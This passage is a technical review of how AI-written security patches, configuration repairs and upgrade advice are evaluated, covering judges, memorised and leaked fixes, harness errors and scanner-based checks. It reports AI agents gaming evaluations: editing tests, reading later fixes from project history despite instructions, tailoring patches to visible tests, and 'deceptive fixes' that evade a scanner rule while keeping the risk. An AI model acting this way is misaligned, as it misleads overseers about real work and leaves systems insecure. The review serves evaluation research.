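With the corrected rubrics, the judge's rejections were much more reliable than its acceptances. It was wrong about 3 of the 52 patches it rejected and 22 of the 63 it accepted. All 115 patches had passed the reproduction test, but the raters considered 71 of them invalid, a false discovery rate of 62%. Keeping only the patches that the judge accepted would lower the rate to 35%. The judge is therefore a useful filter, provided that a person still reads the patches it accepts.

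The judge could call a patch "invalid" for reasons other than failing to fix the bug. In a larger batch, it rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed the reproduction test. Only 27% of the rejections were for missing the root cause. About 61% were for breaking a specific requirement in the rubric, such as a coding style, and some of those patches fixed the bug. All the bugs came from Google's private code, and many were timing errors or uninitialised values, so the results may not carry over to other vulnerabilities.

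Newer figures are much higher, but they measure an easier task. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reports that a model judge agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 cases when deciding whether an audit finding described a known vulnerability. Matching a description to a known flaw doesn't require working out what a code change will do, so the 96% agreement shouldn't be taken as a measure of how accurately a model judges patches.

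### Choosing between several patches

A model can also compare patches with one another without deciding whether any of them is good enough. Team Atlanta gave GPT-5.3 Codex, running in GitHub's Copilot, between 3 and 10 patches for the same vulnerability, all of which had passed the automatic checks. The team told the model that some might still be wrong and asked it to pick the one most likely to be correct. The team had already judged every patch itself, so it could score the model's choices without a new review.

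On vulnerabilities where at least one candidate was wrong, the selector chose a correct patch more often than any single agent produced one, except with 7 and 8 candidates, where it tied with the best agent. Across all the vulnerabilities, it matched or beat the best agent. Three candidates gave the best results on average, and adding more raised the cost without reliably improving the results.

Team Atlanta suggests that a judge can learn more from comparing patches than from seeing one alone. If one patch corrects a length calculation and another just enlarges the buffer, a judge that sees both can more easily notice that the second leaves the calculation wrong.

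The selector can't help when every candidate is wrong, as may have been the case for the PVBench vulnerabilities where no plausible patch passed the developer tests. It would still pick one, with no warning that the patch was wrong.

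## Leaked answers and other effects of the test set-up

No one can tell from a patch alone whether the agent worked out the fix or copied it. AI developers train their models on public code, which includes the maintainers' fixes for old vulnerabilities, and the test environment may also contain the fix. Scores also depend on more ordinary details, such as whether the prompt explains how to build the program.

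### Memorised fixes

Shen and colleagues looked for memorised fixes on SEC-bench with a similarity score called DiffBLEU. It shares its name with the score in NoFunEval but has its own formula, adapted from CodeBLEU:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU(Δ_r, Δ_c) + 0.3 × weighted BLEU(Δ_r, Δ_c) + 0.2 × syntax match(C_r, C_c) + 0.2 × data-flow match(C_r, C_c)

Δ_r and Δ_c are the lines changed by the maintainers' patch and by the AI patch. C_r and C_c are the nearby statements that affect those lines or depend on them. The first two terms compare the edits, and the last two compare the surrounding code. Before comparing the edits, the tool removes comments, replaces literal values such as error messages with placeholders, and keeps added lines separate from deleted ones.

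Shen and colleagues count a patch as memorised if it scores above 0.75. To set this threshold, they had the model Kimi K2.6 write patches for 100 vulnerabilities, and three security researchers voted on whether each patch was substantially similar to the maintainers' fix. They then tested the threshold on another 100 vulnerabilities. The researchers judged every patch above 0.75 to be similar, but only 1.1% of those below it. One patch is 1.1% of about 90, so only about ten patches can have scored above the threshold, and the finding of no false positives is based on those alone.

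Three models then wrote patches for SEC-bench's 300 tasks in two settings. In the first, each model received the sanitizer report and the code that the maintainers had changed, but could not run anything. In the second, each model worked as an agent that could search the whole repository, compile the program and replay the exploit. The table also shows the same agents' results on PATCHBENCH, where the researchers had rewritten the code around each flaw.

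| Model | Agent | Above 0.75 on SEC-bench, model alone | Above 0.75 on SEC-bench, agent | Above 0.75 on PATCHBENCH, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% | 0.9% |

On SEC-bench, the average was 11% for the models alone and 25% for the agents.

### Does a close match mean the model remembered it?

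The researchers who checked the threshold were judging similarity, and two programmers can write similar fixes independently. In OpenEXR, an image library, Codex added the same boundary check as the maintainers, in the same place and with the same return value. Its error message was different, and it also changed the limit of a loop. Codex may have reproduced the fix from its training data, but checking the position first is the obvious repair when a program reads past the end of an array, and there may be only one sensible place to put the check.

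Shen and colleagues suggest that agents match the maintainers' fixes more often than models on their own because seeing more of the code helps the model recall the fix. Another possible explanation is that agents test their patches and so get more of them right, and correct fixes for a small bug tend to look alike. The agents may also have looked up some fixes. According to Le and colleagues, SEC-bench includes each project's full history, which can contain the later fix. If the agents had that history in this experiment, they could have read fixes that the models on their own could not see.

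Memorisation may explain some of the fall to almost nothing on PATCHBENCH, but PATCHBENCH differs from SEC-bench in its choice of vulnerabilities as well as its rewritten code. It contains only vulnerabilities whose fixes are off the crash stack, and about 40% of the patches scored 0 because they changed different places from the reference fix. An agent that edits the wrong function won't match the maintainers' fix, regardless of what it has memorised. Testing agents on the same vulnerabilities with and without the rewriting would separate the effect of memorisation from the effect of the choice of vulnerabilities.

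Vulnerabilities fixed after a model's training cutoff would also make a good control group, because any close matches there would have to be coincidences or lookups. Shen and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Lee and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing 15 SEC-bench tasks from before a model's cutoff with 15 from after. With groups that small and success rates of around one third, a gap of less than about 35 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

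*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) uses a more direct test on SWE-bench Verified. Experts break each issue description into pieces and reveal them to the model one at a time, from broad to specific, before it has seen any of the project's files. They record whether the model can name the affected files, describe the logic of the repair or reproduce the patch. A model might guess a file's name from the issue, but it is hard to see how it could reproduce particular lines of code it has never seen.

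Le and colleagues argue that memorisation can't be the main reason for high scores on exploit replay, because a patch recalled exactly from the maintainers' fix should also pass the developer tests, and many patches don't. This is a good argument against widespread exact recall, but it doesn't rule out exact recall in a quarter of cases, or partial recall in more.

### Answers left in the environment

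CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in the real situation the test is meant to imitate. This is separate from training data contamination and can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model.

Le and colleagues, who are at Northwestern University, found three sources of such leaks in runs of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

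- The fix was available online. The agent found it and followed the same approach, and its patch passed both the exploit replay and the developer test.
- The project's history contained a fix with the same change. The agent's patch followed it almost line by line and also passed both checks.
- An earlier version of the harness gave the agent access to the evaluation files, which included the maintainers' patch. The agent's edits were identical to it.

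Developer tests are no help here, since a copied fix passes them.

The example from the project's history is debatable. The bug was a regression, an old problem that had come back, and the bug report mentioned the earlier issue. Le and colleagues acknowledge that a human developer would have looked up the earlier fix too. CAISI's definition of solution contamination covers fixes from the project's future, but it wouldn't cover using the earlier fix if that fix was already in the project when the bug appeared.

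How often agents use leaked answers varies widely. In tests on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, published in late 2025, CAISI found two tasks that OpenAI's o3 had solved by reading a newer version of the code, and none that the other four models had solved this way. Unsuccessful attempts to take shortcuts were much more common. By contrast, the security company Endor Labs found that SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 had used the project history in 163 of 200 tasks, despite instructions not to.

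### Endor Labs' audit

Endor Labs runs a leaderboard called the Agent Security League, based on SusVibes, the academic benchmark behind *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* Each task starts from an old security fix in a Python project, as Compagna (2026) explains in *Is AI Coding Safe?* The benchmark's creators remove the feature that had been vulnerable, and the agent has to rebuild it from a description without being told about the vulnerability. Hidden tests then check whether the new code is secure. The scores therefore measure secure programming more than repair, but the answers can leak in the same ways as in the patching tasks described so far.

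*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes an audit of the leaderboard in June 2026 that confirmed 182 cases of agents recovering an existing fix. In 137 of them, the model had recalled the fix from training. In 6, the agent found a fixed copy of the code in its workspace, and the other 39 involved project history or the web.

In *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Compagna looked for details that an agent could not have worked out from the task, such as long comments reproduced word for word. These are better evidence of a leaked answer than a high similarity score. One example is a 34-line patch for the numerical library NumPy that matches the maintainers' version character for character, including its odd comments. Another patch cites a CVE number that appears in neither the task nor the code. Compagna gave the model the benefit of the doubt on two other close matches, because the code was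 worded differently and the agent's transcript showed it working out the fix, in one case by basing a size limit on an existing convention in the project.

Claude Fable 5.0 showed a similar mix of recall and other shortcuts in two harnesses. It had 38 confirmed cases in Claude Code, 33 of them recall. Endor Labs later reported 29 confirmed cases in the Cursor editor, 28 of them recall.

Removing the fixes confirmed as memorised can change which model comes first. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) gives the share of tasks that three models completed securely in Claude Code, with and without those fixes.

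| Model | Secure, memorised fixes counted | Secure, memorised fixes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.3% | 37.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 31.8% | 19.6% |

Opus 5 leads when memorised fixes count as successes, but Fable 5.1 leads in the stricter column, which counts them all as failures. The models might have solved some of those tasks without remembering the answer, so if the audit identified the right cases, each model's unaided ability is probably somewhere between its two scores. The order of the top two is therefore uncertain, especially since each model had only one run.

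The audit may contain errors, because a language model makes the final decision on each suspicious case. Some recall is also hard to see in a finished patch. In 12 of Fable 5.1's 17 confirmed cases, the model recalled the structure of the fix but wrote it differently. A score like DiffBLEU would probably miss many of these, so the 25% on SEC-bench could be either too low or too high.

Whether recall should count against a model depends on the purpose of the test. A remembered patch may be fine for a company that needs to fix an old, published vulnerability in its own copy of a library, but recall won't help with a vulnerability that nobody has fixed before.

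### What the prompt tells the agent

Le and colleagues also ran two experiments on how much information the agent gets. Both used the open-source agent OpenCode with Claude Sonnet 4, on the 112 bugs from their comparison of three Claude models.

In the first experiment, the prompt either included the scripts for building and testing the program or left the agent to work these out. In the second, the agent always had the scripts, and the researchers varied whether it also saw the PoC. They tested this only on the Go and C/C++ bugs. The Go PoCs were short programs that the agent could read, while those for C and C++ were mostly opaque input files.

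| Language | Check | No build scripts | Build scripts | Build scripts and PoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ (25 bugs) | Stops the exploit | 72.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| C/C++ (25 bugs) | Passes developer tests | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Go (62 bugs) | Stops the exploit | 72.6% | 69.4% | 95.2% |
| Go (62 bugs) | Passes developer tests | 40.3% | 41.9% | 48.4% |
| Rust (25 bugs) | Stops the exploit | 80.0% | 84.0% | Not tested |
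| Rust (25 bugs) | Passes developer tests | 56.0% | 56.0% | Not tested |

The build scripts mattered most for C and C++, where every project has its own way of building. Go and Rust projects mostly use the same few standard commands, which an agent can guess.

The rise of 20 percentage points for C and C++ represents only five bugs, from 18 to 23, with each condition run once. If the scripts made no difference and exactly five results changed, all five would change in the same direction about 6% of the time. The effect is plausible, but this experiment can't measure its size precisely.

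Le and colleagues conclude that the scripts mainly affect the exploit rate, not the quality of the patches. For C and C++, though, the number of patches that passed the developer tests rose from 7 to 9, in about the same proportion as the exploit rate, so the false discovery rate was about 61% with or without the scripts.

The readable PoC had a clearer effect. With it, the agent stopped the exploit in 59 of the 62 Go bugs, up from 43, but passed the developer tests in only 30, up from 26. The false discovery rate, the share of exploit-stopping patches that failed the developer tests, rose from about 40% to 49%.

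As with GenProg, the agent could see the test that would grade its patch. A Go PoC shows which function the test will call and what result counts as a pass, so an agent can tailor its patch to the test. Some of the gain may have a more legitimate cause, because the researchers wrote 37 of the 62 Go PoCs themselves, and an agent with only the bug report might not have known exactly what they would test.

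Showing the agent the C and C++ PoCs made no difference to either rate. Le and colleagues point out that the files were hard to interpret and that the bug reports already included a sanitizer trace. The agent was also already stopping 92% of the exploits, which left little room for improvement.

### Good patches that the harness fails

Some set-up errors lower scores instead. Le and colleagues noticed that Claude Code was taking far longer than the commands it ran. Before each command, it queried a second, smaller model to check whether the command was safe. The researchers' system had no connection to that model, so Claude Code waited about 120 seconds each time before running the command anyway. Fifteen of these waits would use up the researchers' usual limit of 30 minutes per run.

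The agent's transcript did not show the problem. The researchers found it only by checking a separate log of requests to the models, and they fixed it with a single setting. If they had not checked the log, they could have concluded that the model was bad at large projects, which need the most commands.

Time limits can also affect scores, even when the test runs properly. Haynes (2026) reports in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that Fable 5.0 exceeded Endor Labs' 40-minute limit in 15 of its 200 runs and that GPT-6 Astra timed out on 29 tasks. These models might have scored higher with more time. But users pay partly for speed, so a timeout isn't always a fault in the test. Stating the limit next to the score lets readers decide whether timeouts should count against a model.

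Colliding test files were the most common incidental problem that Le and colleagues studied, appearing in about 32% of cases in one full run, compared with about 5% for overly broad file permissions. In one case, an agent correctly fixed a flaw in the Go web framework Fiber and extended an existing test to cover it. The maintainers had changed the same test in their own fix, and the harness could not add their version because the text no longer matched. The harness recorded the patch as a failure without running the developer test.

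The 32% is the share of cases with a collision. It includes some patches that would have been wrong anyway, so it is not the share of good patches that failed. Le and colleagues now restore the affected test files before they add the maintainers' versions. This also protects against the opposite error, where an agent gets a better score by weakening or deleting a test. CAISI caught several models editing tests on SWE-bench Verified, but its harness restored the files before grading, so the edits had no effect.

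The Endor Labs audit found scoring errors in both directions. The old method counted failed tests without checking which ones had failed. For the image library Pillow, it allowed three failures because some of the ordinary tests were unreliable. One agent's code failed two tests, including the security test, but the harness recorded it as secure because two failures were within the limit.

### How common these problems are

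Le and colleagues checked 13 existing benchmarks and datasets for nine such factors. Five are benchmarks used with AI agents, including SWE-bench and SEC-bench. Another five were built for older repair tools, and three are collections of vulnerabilities with no way to run a patch. PATCHBENCH and PVBench are not among them. The main findings were:

- Six benchmarks, including SEC-bench, include the project's full history without removing later fixes.
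- None blocks internet access at the network level.
- None controls for the form of the PoC or says how it might affect scores.
- Only SWE-bench and PatchAgent state their time limits.
- None of the five agent benchmarks deals with all nine factors.

Le and colleagues didn't run these benchmarks, so their survey shows where leaks and errors are possible but not whether they affected any published score.

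The researchers propose that anyone reporting a score should publish five things:

1. The exact prompt, including any instructions specific to one task.
2. The tools the agent could use and what it could reach on the network.
3. Where the source code came from and how the researchers removed later fixes from it.
4. The checks that decided whether a patch passed.
5. An analysis of the failures by type, such as a failed build, a failed developer test, a timeout or an error in the harness.

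They also recommend reporting results with and without optional help, such as a proof-of-concept exploit. This takes little work compared with building a benchmark, and it would show readers how much of a score depends on the help.

### Countermeasures

Testing on recent vulnerabilities reduces the chance that a model has memorised the fix, but an agent with internet access can still look it up. The tasks also need to be replaced over time, because newer models may have been trained on the fixes, and their scores would then not be comparable with those of older models that had not seen the answers.

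Planted flaws avoid both problems, at least until someone publishes them. The AI Cyber Challenge used 63 of them, but writing them by hand is expensive. Rewriting the code around old vulnerabilities, as PATCHBENCH does, is easier to scale. Endor Labs is considering something similar with the SusVibes team. Shen and colleagues warn that AI developers could train future models on PATCHBENCH too, though the same method can produce new tasks.

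Isolating the agent stops it from looking up a fix, but not from remembering one from its training data. In Le and colleagues' standard set-up, the agent gets a copy of the project without its earlier or later history, has no internet access, and can't read the evaluation files. Too much isolation can make a task unfairly hard, since many programs need other software before they will build. CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified for this reason, and o3 used it to find newer code. Le and colleagues instead install the necessary software before the agent starts.

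Instructions help prevent some shortcuts. After Endor Labs tightened its prompt, Compagna found that an agent had used project history in only one of Fable 5.0's 38 cases. But most of the other cases involved recall, and telling a model not to remember something has little effect. Endor Labs therefore uses stricter prompts and a cleaned workspace, then searches for signs of copying afterwards.

Endor Labs also uses some badly designed tests to look for recalled answers. A few of its tasks have security tests so closely tied to the maintainers' fix that an honest, correct solution would almost certainly fail. The company excludes these tasks from its scores but still gives them to the agents, and inspects any run that passes. Five of Fable 5.0's 33 recall cases came from these tasks.

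## Configuration changes, upgrades and written advice

Configuration changes, upgrades and written advice can fail as patches do, by stopping the known attack but leaving the flaw open. Human experts gave advice that failed this way in 2021 for Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j.

### Log4Shell's mitigation advice

Log4j had a feature called lookups, which replaced specially formatted expressions in log messages with values from elsewhere. One kind of lookup used JNDI, a Java interface for fetching objects, including from other computers. Through this vulnerability, CVE-2021-44228, an attacker who could get text into the log, for instance by typing it into a login form, could make Log4j fetch code from the attacker's server and run it.

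Apache, the foundation that maintains Log4j, at first advised users to upgrade to version 2.15.0 or, on version 2.10 and later, to set `log4j2.formatMsgNoLookups` to true. The setting turned off lookups in log messages, but it left at least two routes open:

- An administrator can put a lookup in the layout of the log's lines. For example, `${ctx:loginId}` adds the user's login name to each line. If the login name was itself a JNDI lookup, Log4j carried that out too. The setting had no effect here, because the lookup came from the layout and not from the message.
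- Some programs build their messages with `Logger.printf` or with a custom message factory. Log4j could still perform lookups in those messages.

Version 2.15.0 did not fully close the first route either, so the remaining flaw got its own number, CVE-2021-45046. Apache originally rated it 3.7 out of 10, as a flaw that let attackers crash a program. Apache raised the rating to 9.0 after researchers found that attackers could also use it to run code. Apache's security page now lists the setting under "Older (discredited) mitigation measures".

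| Advice | What it left open |
|---|---|
| Set `formatMsgNoLookups` to true | Lookups in layouts, `printf` messages and custom message factories |
| Upgrade to 2.15.0 | Lookups in layouts |
| Delete the `JndiLookup` class from the library | Other kinds of lookup, which can crash the program or leak private data |
| Upgrade to 2.16.0 | Lookups in layouts that refer to themselves and crash the program |
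| Upgrade to 2.17.0 | Code execution by an attacker who can already edit the logging configuration |

On a server with an ordinary layout and logging calls, the published exploit would have failed once the setting was on, so replaying it there would not have revealed any flaw in the advice.

### What a clean rescan proves

Many companies describe their cloud systems in text files, a practice called infrastructure as code. Terraform files describe servers, networks and permissions. Kubernetes files describe how to run containers, which are programs packaged with the other software they need. A scanner such as Checkov checks the files against a list of rules and reports each violation as a finding.

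A tester can check a repaired file by rerunning the scanner, seeing whether the configuration still deploys, or attacking the deployed system. Rerunning the scanner is by far the easiest, and most published results depend on it.

A clean rescan shows that the rule no longer matches, which is not always the same as the risk being gone. Ye, Le and Babar (2025), in *LLMSecConfig*, print the code of one Checkov rule, which is meant to stop a process in a container from gaining more privileges than its parent. The rule passes if a single field, `allowPrivilegeEscalation`, is false. This invented configuration would satisfy it:

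```yaml
securityContext:
  allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
  capabilities:
    add: ["SYS_ADMIN"]
```

But Ye and colleagues point out that granting the `SYS_ADMIN` capability overrides the field and sets it back to true. Another rule may flag the capability, so it makes sense to rerun all the rules, not only the one that raised the finding.

Deleting the flagged server or storage bucket from the configuration file also clears the finding, much as GenProg "repaired" programs by deleting features. A rescan can also report a problem that has already been fixed. For example, Amazon's cloud lets a customer turn on disk encryption by default for a whole region, but a scanner that reads only one file would still report the missing encryption setting.

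The measured success rate also depends on the scanner. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, asked models to write new Terraform files for 17 scenarios. The files Claude Opus 4 wrote with detailed security instructions had a pass rate of 23.1% on Checkov and 92.5% on Trivy, another scanner. The study didn't test repairs, but switching scanners could change a repair study's success rate just as much.

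### Models repairing Kubernetes and Terraform files

The highest published success rate comes from LLMSecConfig. Ye and colleagues took Kubernetes files from 1,000 popular projects and kept 1,000 files in which Checkov had found a problem. The model got Checkov's output, the source code of the rule and the vendor's documentation, and had up to five attempts at each file. A file passed if Checkov found no problems in it afterward.

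Mistral Large 2 passed on 94.3% of the files and GPT-4o-mini on 40.2%. Both are old models now. The gap is smaller than it looks, because a file failed if even one finding remained. GPT-4o-mini often left one or two in a file, but it still cut the total number of findings by 91%.

Showing the model the rule's source code is like showing a student the marking scheme. Ye and colleagues tested how much each kind of information helped Mistral Large 2:

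| Information given to the model | Files that passed |
|---|---|
| Scanner output | 88.0% |
| Scanner output and rule's source code | 90.3% |
| Scanner output and documentation | 65.2% |
| All three | 94.3% |

The documentation explains why a setting is dangerous, but providing it alone made the results worse. The source code shows exactly what will pass. This doesn't prove that the model wrote fixes just to satisfy the rules, but the experiment could not have detected whether it did. The paper also says its method preserves how the application works, but none of its measurements test this.

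*GenKubeSec* (2024) describes a model that finds misconfigurations in Kubernetes files, explains them and recommends fixes in words. A Kubernetes expert validated the output. The paper leaves generating corrected files to future work, so there was no repaired configuration to test.

Success rates were much lower when models had only one attempt. In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick on 50 Terraform and 20 Kubernetes files, each of which broke a different Checkov rule. A repair counted as verified if the file was still readable, passed the original rule and broke no new ones. Every repair produced a readable file, but only 32–50% were verified.

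In one case the file described a server with an unencrypted disk. Sonnet 4.6 left the disk unencrypted and removed the server's public internet address. A hurried reviewer might have approved the change because it looks like a security improvement. It would also have cut off any customers who needed to reach the server.

Sonnet 4.6 made this mistake with a prompt that named the broken rule and the affected lines. On Terraform, all three models did worse with this prompt than with a basic one that asked them to fix the misconfiguration without identifying it. The detailed prompt also required the answer in a strict data format, which may have caused the worse results.

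When Chauhan returned the scanner's results to the models and allowed two more attempts, 68–92% of the repairs were verified. Sonnet 4.6, for example, encrypted the disk on its second attempt. With this feedback, Llama 4 Maverick beat the best Claude model without it, at a twelfth of the cost per verified fix. But the same scanner supplied the feedback and checked the repairs. The three conditions also have gaps, since deleting the flagged item would normally meet all of them, and a repair could break a rule in a second place without penalty if the file had already broken that rule somewhere.

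The files came from Checkov's test suite, where the maintainers keep small examples to test each rule. Real configurations are longer and their parts depend on one another, so the rates may not apply to them.

Repeated attempts can also make a file worse. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) points out that earlier studies of repeated Terraform repair report the best result reached so far, which can't go down. If a file passes 80% of the checks after the second round and 60% after the third, these studies report 80%, but someone who takes the latest version gets a file that passes 60%.

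### Looking behind the scanner

*TerraProbe* went further than the other repair studies in checking what a cleared finding meant. Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026), in *TerraProbe*, collected 288 Terraform repairs, 96 each from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of each model's 96, 68 were for real files from public projects and 28 for files with a planted defect. The models had one attempt and knew which finding to fix. These are the results for the Gemini model:

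| Check | Repairs that passed |
|---|---|
| The targeted finding is gone | 83.3% |
| A full rescan finds nothing | 10.4% |
| Terraform can produce a plan | 39.6% |
| The plan can be compared with the one from before the repair | 38.5% |

A plan is Terraform's list of the changes it would make to the cloud system. Producing one is a reasonable test of whether a configuration would deploy, though some errors appear only during deployment.

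The two big drops are weak evidence that clearing a finding is a poor standard, although Alsaid and colleagues treat the fall from 83.3% to the lower figures as their central evidence for that claim. The prompt told the models to leave unrelated parts of the file alone, so a model that obeyed would fail the full rescan whenever the file had other problems to begin with. And many of the real files could not produce a plan even before the repair, because the test environment lacked software they needed. A workaround for this raised the number of real files that reached the comparison from 14 to 45 out of 68.

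The 14 repairs that reached it in the main experiment are better evidence. Human reviewers judged 10 of them (71.4%) to be "deceptive fixes", which clear the finding by using a gap between what the rule checks and what the security policy requires. In one recurring type, an access policy gave a user permission over every resource in the account, and the model rearranged the policy so that it no longer matched the rule but still granted the permission.

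A result of 10 out of 14 comes from a very small sample, so the true rate for similar files could be anywhere from about 42% to 92%. The other models' rates were between 57% and 71%. The differences between models were not statistically significant, so the paper concludes that the problem is systemic and not specific to one model. But with so few cases, even a large difference could have been statistically insignificant.

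An earlier experiment that Alsaid and colleagues cite had a lower error rate. A GPT-4 system cleared 84.7% of Checkov's alarms, but 20.4% of its apparent successes either broke Terraform's format or didn't address the misconfiguration. This false discovery rate combines files that would not deploy with files that would deploy and stay insecure.

### Deploying the fix and attacking it

LLMSecConfig, IaC-Guard-V and TerraProbe did not deploy their fixes, so none of them shows whether an attack that worked on the original system fails on the repaired one.

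Deployment is slow and costs money, but researchers have done it for new configurations. IaCGen, which Chauhan cites, tests whether generated configurations deploy in 153 Amazon cloud scenarios. Models succeeded in 54.6–91.6% of the scenarios within ten rounds of feedback.

A configuration fix could be tested by attacking the deployed system, much as a software patch is tested by replaying an exploit. If the finding was a storage bucket open to the public, the tester would deploy the original configuration, download a file without a password, apply the fix and try the download again, which should now fail. The tester would also need to confirm that a legitimate user can still download the file, because a fix that locks everyone out would also stop the attack. Infrastructure files seldom come with tests for legitimate access, so somebody has to find out who is supposed to have it.

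Firewall rules need the same pair of tests, one with traffic the rule should block and one with traffic it should let through. A rule can also block only some versions of an attack. For Log4Shell, blocking outgoing connections to LDAP servers (one type of server that JNDI can fetch from) would have stopped the best-known version. It would not have stopped a lookup that copied private data into the log, since that needs no outside server.

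There is little evidence on how well models write such rules. Kubernetes network policies, which control which containers may communicate, are the closest thing to firewall rules in the repair studies. Ye and colleagues found that Mistral Large 2 still had trouble with complex network configurations, but they again tested only with a Checkov scan and sent no traffic.

### Recommended upgrades

The usual advice for a flaw in a library is to install a newer version. The recommended version has to exist, contain the fix and work with the program that calls the library.

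Checking that a version exists only takes a search of the package registry, the public index where developers publish their libraries. Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded* reports on 36,870 upgrade recommendations by GPT-5 for libraries in four registries, of which 10,235 (27.8%) were for versions that did not exist. Digital Today dates the recommendations to between June and August 2025. GPT-5 had no access to the registries, and it also stated how confident it was in its recommendations.

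| GPT-5's confidence | Recommendations | Version did not exist |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1,359 | 1.7% |
| Medium | 23,463 | 19.2% |
| Low | 12,048 | 47.4% |

Sonatype's table shows that only 23 of the 10,235 versions the model invented came with high confidence. This is evidence against Sonatype's statement that the most alarming finding is that the model makes dangerous mistakes "with high confidence". The confidence ratings were fairly informative but not very useful, because so few recommendations were rated high and nearly a fifth of those rated medium were still wrong.

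An invented version number is a fairly harmless error, because the installation fails and the developer notices. An invented library name is worse, since an attacker can register the name and publish malware under it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated an earlier test for invented names on five newer models and found that they invented far fewer, but that attackers could still exploit them.

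Recommending a dangerous version that exists does more damage than recommending one that doesn't. Sonatype found that GPT-5's advice would have made 345 components less secure. Its recommendations included releases of two small JavaScript libraries, color and color-string, that attackers had altered to steal cryptocurrency. The attackers altered them after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have identified the compromised releases without looking them up.

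Across 856 business applications, GPT-5's recommendations raised Sonatype's security score by an average of 120%. Installing the latest version of everything raised it by 267%, but Sonatype estimates that this would take 314 hours of work per application, mostly to repair code that the new versions broke. The score combines the number and severity of known vulnerabilities, so it doesn't show whether a recommended version contained the fix for any particular vulnerability.

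Sonatype sells a service that gives AI agents live data about libraries, and its report presents that service as the solution. Sonatype's tool invented no versions, as expected, because it checks each one against the registry. An ordinary coding agent with internet access could do the same check, so 27.8% is a poor estimate for it.

In March, Williams (2026) reported in *Sonatype finds live data beats larger AI models on upgrades* on a follow-up covering seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. According to Compare the Cloud, about 1 in 16 recommendations were still invented, and the newer models more often advised making no change. A model that recommends no change can't invent a version, but it may leave a known vulnerability in place, so a lower rate of invention doesn't necessarily mean the advice is better. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer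 models since the article appeared.

Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* also reports that a small model with live data left 19 fewer critical and 38 fewer high-severity vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, which costs 71 times as much per token. The company has an obvious interest in that result too, but it is plausible because the task mostly requires looking up current facts.

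A tester can check whether a version contains the fix by installing that version and replaying the exploit. Trusting the advisory is quicker but less reliable, as Log4j 2.15.0 and the faulty advisories in *X.js* showed.

### Upgrades and the code that depends on them

A secure version can still break the program that uses it. An undated article, *1 in 5 AI-Generated Security Patches That Pass Tests Still Break Production*, describes a benchmark called SCA RemBench, which tried three AI coding tools on 25 open-source projects with known vulnerabilities. It gives three examples of patches that looked fine:

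- In quic-go, a networking library, the patch used an error value from the wrong package. Go programs often recognise a problem by comparing the error they receive with a fixed value. The code compiled, because both values were errors, but the comparison failed when the program ran.
- In the web framework Express.js, the patch replaced some helper functions with empty ones. No test covered them, and the program stopped reading parts of web addresses correctly.
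- In urllib3, a Python library for web requests, the patch added an unnecessary layer that hid a new feature of the secure version.

The quic-go and Express.js errors are believable and similar to ones that developer tests have caught in other studies. The evidence for the headline figure of "1 in 5" is much weaker. The figure appears to come from an average of about 82 out of 100 on a score that weights compatibility (50%), correctness (30%) and precision (20%). An average of 82 could mean that every patch was slightly flawed, or that most were perfect and a few were useless. The article also describes the urllib3 patch as having "technically worked", so it is not an example of a broken program.

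The article does not name who created the benchmark or explain how they determined that a patch failed in production. Until there is a fuller account, the examples are useful as a list of things to test for, but the 20% should not be used as a failure rate.

### Written advice and catalogue answers

A model may read about an attack and give written advice, such as restricting administrator accounts, rather than a file or a version number. *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of advice with 500 questions based on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. The catalogue links each technique to general countermeasures, called mitigations.

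To make a question, GPT-5 rewrote the description of a technique as a short story about an attack. The model under test then had to name the mitigations that the catalogue links to that technique. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are in the catalogue's list) and recall (the share of the catalogue's list that the model named):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

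In one question, an attacker with an administrator's password schedules a malicious program to run at night. The catalogue lists four mitigations: managing user accounts, managing privileged accounts, configuring the operating system and auditing. Suppose a model names the first two and adds one that isn't listed, blocking unapproved programs. Its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 2/4, so its F1 is 0.57. The extra answer lowers the score, although blocking unapproved programs might well have stopped this attack.

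GPT-5 scored 32.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 28.4%. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, later got about 41% for GPT-5.4 and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also raised the open model Gemma 4's score from 0% with the benchmark's original procedure to 21.5% by standardising the prompts, the settings and the way of reading answers.

With web search, GPT-5's score rose from 32.6% to 51.9%. Alam and colleagues attribute the gain to better retrieval and reasoning, and they had reworded the questions to make the answers harder to find. But in the example they print, the model cites the ATT&CK page that the answer key comes from. In that example, an attacker had plugged a remote-control device into an office computer. Without search, GPT-5 recommended separating the network so that nobody could reach the device, which was marked wrong. With search, it found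 ATT&CK's answer, restricting hardware installation, though either measure might have worked.

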